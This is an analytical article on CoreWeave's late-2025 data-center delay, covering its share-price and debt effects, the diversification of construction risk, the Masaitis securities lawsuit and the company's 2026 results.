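About half of the fall in CoreWeave's share price came before the company announced a data-center delay. Some investors may have expected one because Core Scientific had disclosed delays, but AI shares were already under pressure. Dow Jones attributed the decline partly to fears of an AI bubble, the failed merger and public criticism from Jim Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) known for predicting the collapse of the energy company Enron. His criticism can't be matched to a particular day's fall, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the other causes.

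The 16.3% drop on 11 November is the best measure of the announcement's effect, but the announcement covered more than the delay. The new revenue forecast of $5.05–5.15 billion was below the $5.29 billion analysts had expected. Agrawal also said that capex in 2026 would be well over double the 2025 figure, which meant more borrowing. In the company's favor, the revenue backlog of $55.6 billion beat the $50 billion that Fortune (2025) described as Wall Street's benchmark. Intrator's confused account of how many sites were late probably added to the drop.

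Investors cut CoreWeave's market value by far more than the delay itself could have cost. The company had roughly 500 million shares, so the one-day fall in its share price amounted to about $8.6 billion. If the delay had pushed back all of OpenAI's $11.9 billion contract by three months, the contract's present value would have fallen by about $230 million at an 8% interest rate. Most of the $8.6 billion must therefore reflect something else, such as the chance of more delays, doubts about the executives' forecasts, or worry about debt.

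Debt mattered more to investors in December. Oracle, a large cloud provider, reported unexpectedly high capital spending, and borrowing costs rose for many technology companies. The annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached 7.9% of the amount insured. The same week, CoreWeave priced a $2.25 billion convertible bond, which lenders can exchange for shares. CoreWeave's first-quarter report, *1Q26 10-Q* (2026), gives an effective interest rate of 2% on this bond, compared with 10% on the company's ordinary bonds. But existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company if the lenders convert.

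### Operational risk, debt or demand

Barclays analysts thought the quarter had exposed an operational risk that investors had long feared. According to Bisnow, they called it the first time the issue had come up in the young AI infrastructure industry, and a reminder that large AI data centers are "not easy engineering projects". Core Scientific had already reported some delays in February, but a delay large enough to change a leading neocloud's forecasts was new.

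Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, was more worried about CoreWeave's finances. He told Dow Jones that the company had the "ugliest balance sheet in technology, by far". Its operating margin was about 4%, less than half the interest rate on most of its debt, though the two aren't directly comparable because the margin is a percentage of revenue and the interest rate is a percentage of debt. The dollar amounts are better evidence for his point, since a 4% margin on third-quarter revenue is about $55 million, while interest was $311 million.

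Luria disputed optimists' view that CoreWeave's profits would catch up as it grew, saying that it was already large and that "there is no scaling going on here". The next year's results mostly support him. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 168% higher than a year earlier, and net interest expense was $846 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Interest had risen 172%, so it took up about 23% of revenue in both quarters. Interest for the first and third quarters of 2026 alone came to $1.38 billion, slightly more than the top of CoreWeave's forecast for full-year adjusted operating income.

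Bisnow suggested a more favorable reading, in which the delay was evidence against an AI bubble. CoreWeave was short of space for a customer that had already signed, so it was not building on speculation. Its backlog has since grown, reaching $132.5 billion by the third quarter of 2026, which also suggests that demand was real. But a signed contract shows only that a customer wants the computing power now, not that AI companies will earn enough to keep paying for years. A take-or-pay clause is worth little if the customer runs out of money. Strong demand also doesn't get data centers finished on time or lower CoreWeave's interest costs.

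### Whether delays matter less as CoreWeave grows

Kash Rangan of Goldman Sachs asked on the November 2025 call when disruptions outside CoreWeave's control would stop affecting its revenue outlook. Intrator answered that each site would matter less as the portfolio grew. The arithmetic is right, since the Denton cluster of about 260 MW equaled 44% of the 590 MW CoreWeave was running but would be only 9% of its 2.9 GW of contracted power. By the end of June 2026, active power had passed 1.5 GW across 51 data centers, according to CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026), and the Denton cluster would have been about 17% of that.

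Intrator's example, a 100 MW data center running a week or two late, was much milder than the delay at Denton, where 260 MW was several months late. If "several" means three, CoreWeave lost about 17 times as much capacity, measured in megawatt-weeks, as it would have in a two-week delay at 100 MW.

Growth also helps much less if sites tend to be late together. Suppose CoreWeave has *n* projects of equal size. The delay on each varies around its average with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the correlation between any two projects' delays is *ρ*. The standard deviation of the average delay is then:

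*σ* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *ρ*)

With ten projects and independent delays (*ρ* = 0), the average delay varies only 0.32 times as much as the delay on a single project. If the correlation is 0.5, the figure is 0.74, and adding more projects barely helps because it can't fall below 0.71. Diversification also doesn't reduce the average delay. If sites typically arrive six weeks late, a portfolio of a hundred will also be about six weeks late, unless CoreWeave allows for that in its forecasts.

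Intrator said that CoreWeave had 32 data centers and that each was "independent", but on the same call he also called the delays a "systemic problem" that the industry would face for the foreseeable future. Both descriptions fit part of the evidence. Rain at Denton does not delay a site in Pennsylvania, but a shortage of transformers or electricians can delay both, as can a new generation of Nvidia chips that needs different cooling. Buildings from the same landlord also share its management and contractors.

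The results for late 2025 look more like independent delays than delays with a shared cause, because Agrawal attributed the problem to one provider and CoreWeave still added about 260 MW in the fourth quarter. But this is only one episode, and the causes that could delay several sites at once remained. In June 2026, CoreWeave's executives still named powered shells as the main bottleneck.

There is less evidence from other companies. Dow Jones reported in December 2025 that shares in Oracle and the chip designer Broadcom had fallen by double-digit percentages after both said some spending would come later than investors had hoped. It linked the falls to wider concern about construction delays and supply shortages. Investors therefore reacted badly to postponement elsewhere too, but spending can slip for many reasons, so the report is weak evidence that Oracle's buildings were late for the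 same reasons as CoreWeave's.

CoreWeave's lenders have allowed for late buildings in at least one contract. In March 2026 the company arranged an $8.5 billion delayed-draw loan, available until the end of June 2027. Repayment of principal would normally start by then, but CoreWeave disclosed that it can start earlier if a site misses its delivery requirements. CoreWeave might then have to begin repaying the loan while the late site is earning nothing. Even so, the delay evidently did not deter lenders with a claim on specific equipment and contracts. The floating-rate part of the loan cost 2.25 percentage points over the SOFR benchmark, compared with 4 points on a similar loan the previous summer.

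### Building its own sites

On the day of the earnings call, Intrator described building its own data centers as one way of "de-risking delivery across the broader portfolio" for CoreWeave, Bisnow reported. The company had announced an investment of more than $6 billion in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and was developing the Kenilworth, New Jersey, site in a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl.

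Building the Denton site itself would probably have helped CoreWeave with only some of the problems there. CoreWeave could have planned the building and the chips together, which might have reduced late redesigns, and it would have heard about trouble from its own managers. It could also have decided which sites got scarce contractors first. But it would still have faced the same storms and shortages. Owning the site may not have given it much more information, because it already had a large team helping its landlords deliver and was paying for most of the construction at Core Scientific.

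As an owner, CoreWeave also has to pay for cost overruns, at least some of which a tenant can leave to the landlord. Its limited experience as a developer, which it had acknowledged in its prospectus, makes overruns more likely. The main benefit of Lancaster and Kenilworth may be that they add two more sources of finished space, which helps to the extent that their delays are independent of other developers' delays.

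### The shareholder lawsuit

On 12 January 2026, investor Raymond Masaitis sued CoreWeave, Intrator, Agrawal and co-founder Brannin McBee in federal court in New Jersey. The case, *Masaitis v. CoreWeave*, is a proposed class action for people who bought CoreWeave securities between 28 March and 15 December 2025. Masaitis (2026) alleges in *Class Action Complaint* that the defendants overstated CoreWeave's ability to meet demand and understated the risk of relying on a single data-center supplier. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026) summarized the claim as being that CoreWeave promised more capacity than it could deliver.

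Masaitis is suing mainly under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, which prohibit securities fraud. A missed forecast is not enough to win; he must prove that the defendants knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important, and that investors relied on the misleading statements and lost money as a result. Under a 1995 law, the complaint must also include facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, or the judge can dismiss it before Masaitis can obtain CoreWeave's internal documents. The same law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering.

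The complaint relies heavily on the executives' public statements. In August 2025, Intrator called powered shells the industry's choke point, yet CoreWeave raised its revenue guidance. On 9 September, McBee told a Goldman Sachs conference that the shortage was "honestly worsening", and the company did not change the guidance. Masaitis argues that this amounted to an assurance that CoreWeave had enough space. He says the three executives sold more than 6.6 million shares for over $637 million during the period, and he presents this as a motive.

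These statements also help the defense, because they show executives warning investors about the shortage. Masaitis needs evidence that they knew a particular landlord would deliver too late for CoreWeave to meet its forecast. Core Scientific's delays in February and August are his best evidence so far. The unconfirmed report that Microsoft had already reduced its contracts because of Denton would be stronger evidence if internal documents supported it. CoreWeave can point out that Core Scientific was still telling its own investors on 30 October that it was on track.

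Masaitis cannot show that every investor listened to CoreWeave's calls, so he plans to prove reliance through the "fraud-on-the-market" presumption, which holds that the price in an efficient market reflects all important public information, including false statements. But Core Scientific's warnings were public too. If the market was efficient, CoreWeave's share price should already have reflected them, and CoreWeave could argue that it had hidden nothing. Masaitis might answer that investors could not tell from those warnings how badly CoreWeave's own revenue would suffer.

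Losses will be easier to prove for some dates than others. The complaint ties the alleged fraud to three falls in the share price, on 30 October, 11 November and 16 December. Together they account for $28.94 of the $70.43 decline since 29 October, or 41%. The November fall followed directly from the lowered guidance. The October fall followed a shareholder vote, which revealed nothing about construction. The December article named the site and its intended customer, but the fall that day was small and came during a wider decline.

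CoreWeave called the claims "without merit" in its report for the first quarter of 2026 and promised to defend itself vigorously. It could not estimate a possible loss and had set no money aside. Three other shareholders had made much the same allegations in derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's officers and directors on the company's behalf. The court combined those three suits on 1 April. The Masaitis case was still a proposed class action at that stage.

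### CoreWeave's record in 2026

The shares recovered for a time. Nvidia bought about 23 million new shares in January 2026 at $87.20 each, close to the price just after the delay announcement. In April, CoreWeave sold another 9 million privately at $109.00, above the price before the announcement. In August, the shares rose 19% after second-quarter results, even though losses had doubled and CoreWeave had used almost $6 billion more cash than it generated, according to Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026). Investors seem to have treated the delay as a temporary problem, though by then CoreWeave had also signed a lot of new business.

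The shares slumped again as investors worried that rising interest rates would make it harder for CoreWeave to raise capital. They closed at $77.81 in mid-October and opened the next day at $71.79, according to SueWallSt's *CoreWeave Investigation Notice* (2026), a law firm's appeal to shareholders. By 10 November, the shares had lost more than 40% in a month. Yields on some CoreWeave bonds had passed 16%, according to Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026).

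Higher interest rates make any future delay more expensive. Financing $2.8 billion of idle equipment costs about $56 million a quarter at 8% and $112 million at 16%. The second figure is an upper estimate, because CoreWeave buys most of its equipment with cheaper secured loans. Agrawal said the company would tie new debt to specific contracts and did not plan to issue more parent-company debt at those yields. Intrator expected most of the capital for 2027 to come from customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia. Customers who pay more in advance would also have more money at risk if a building is late.

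On 10 November 2026, exactly a year after cutting its 2025 guidance, CoreWeave raised its guidance for 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, above the $3.55 billion analysts expected, but the loss per share was also larger than expected. The company now forecast annual revenue of $13.0–13.3 billion, up from $12.4–13.2 billion, and adjusted operating income of $1.275–1.375 billion, up from $960 million to $1.15 billion. The shares rose more than 5% in late trading. The results give some support to Intrator's claim that growth would absorb delays, since any delays in 2026 had not stopped CoreWeave from raising its forecast.

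But CoreWeave still depended on the fourth quarter at least as much as before. Subtracting the first three quarters' revenue from the new forecast leaves $4.7–5.0 billion for the fourth, at least $1 billion more than in the third. The fourth quarter would bring in about 37% of the year's revenue, compared with 30% in the forecast CoreWeave gave in November 2025.
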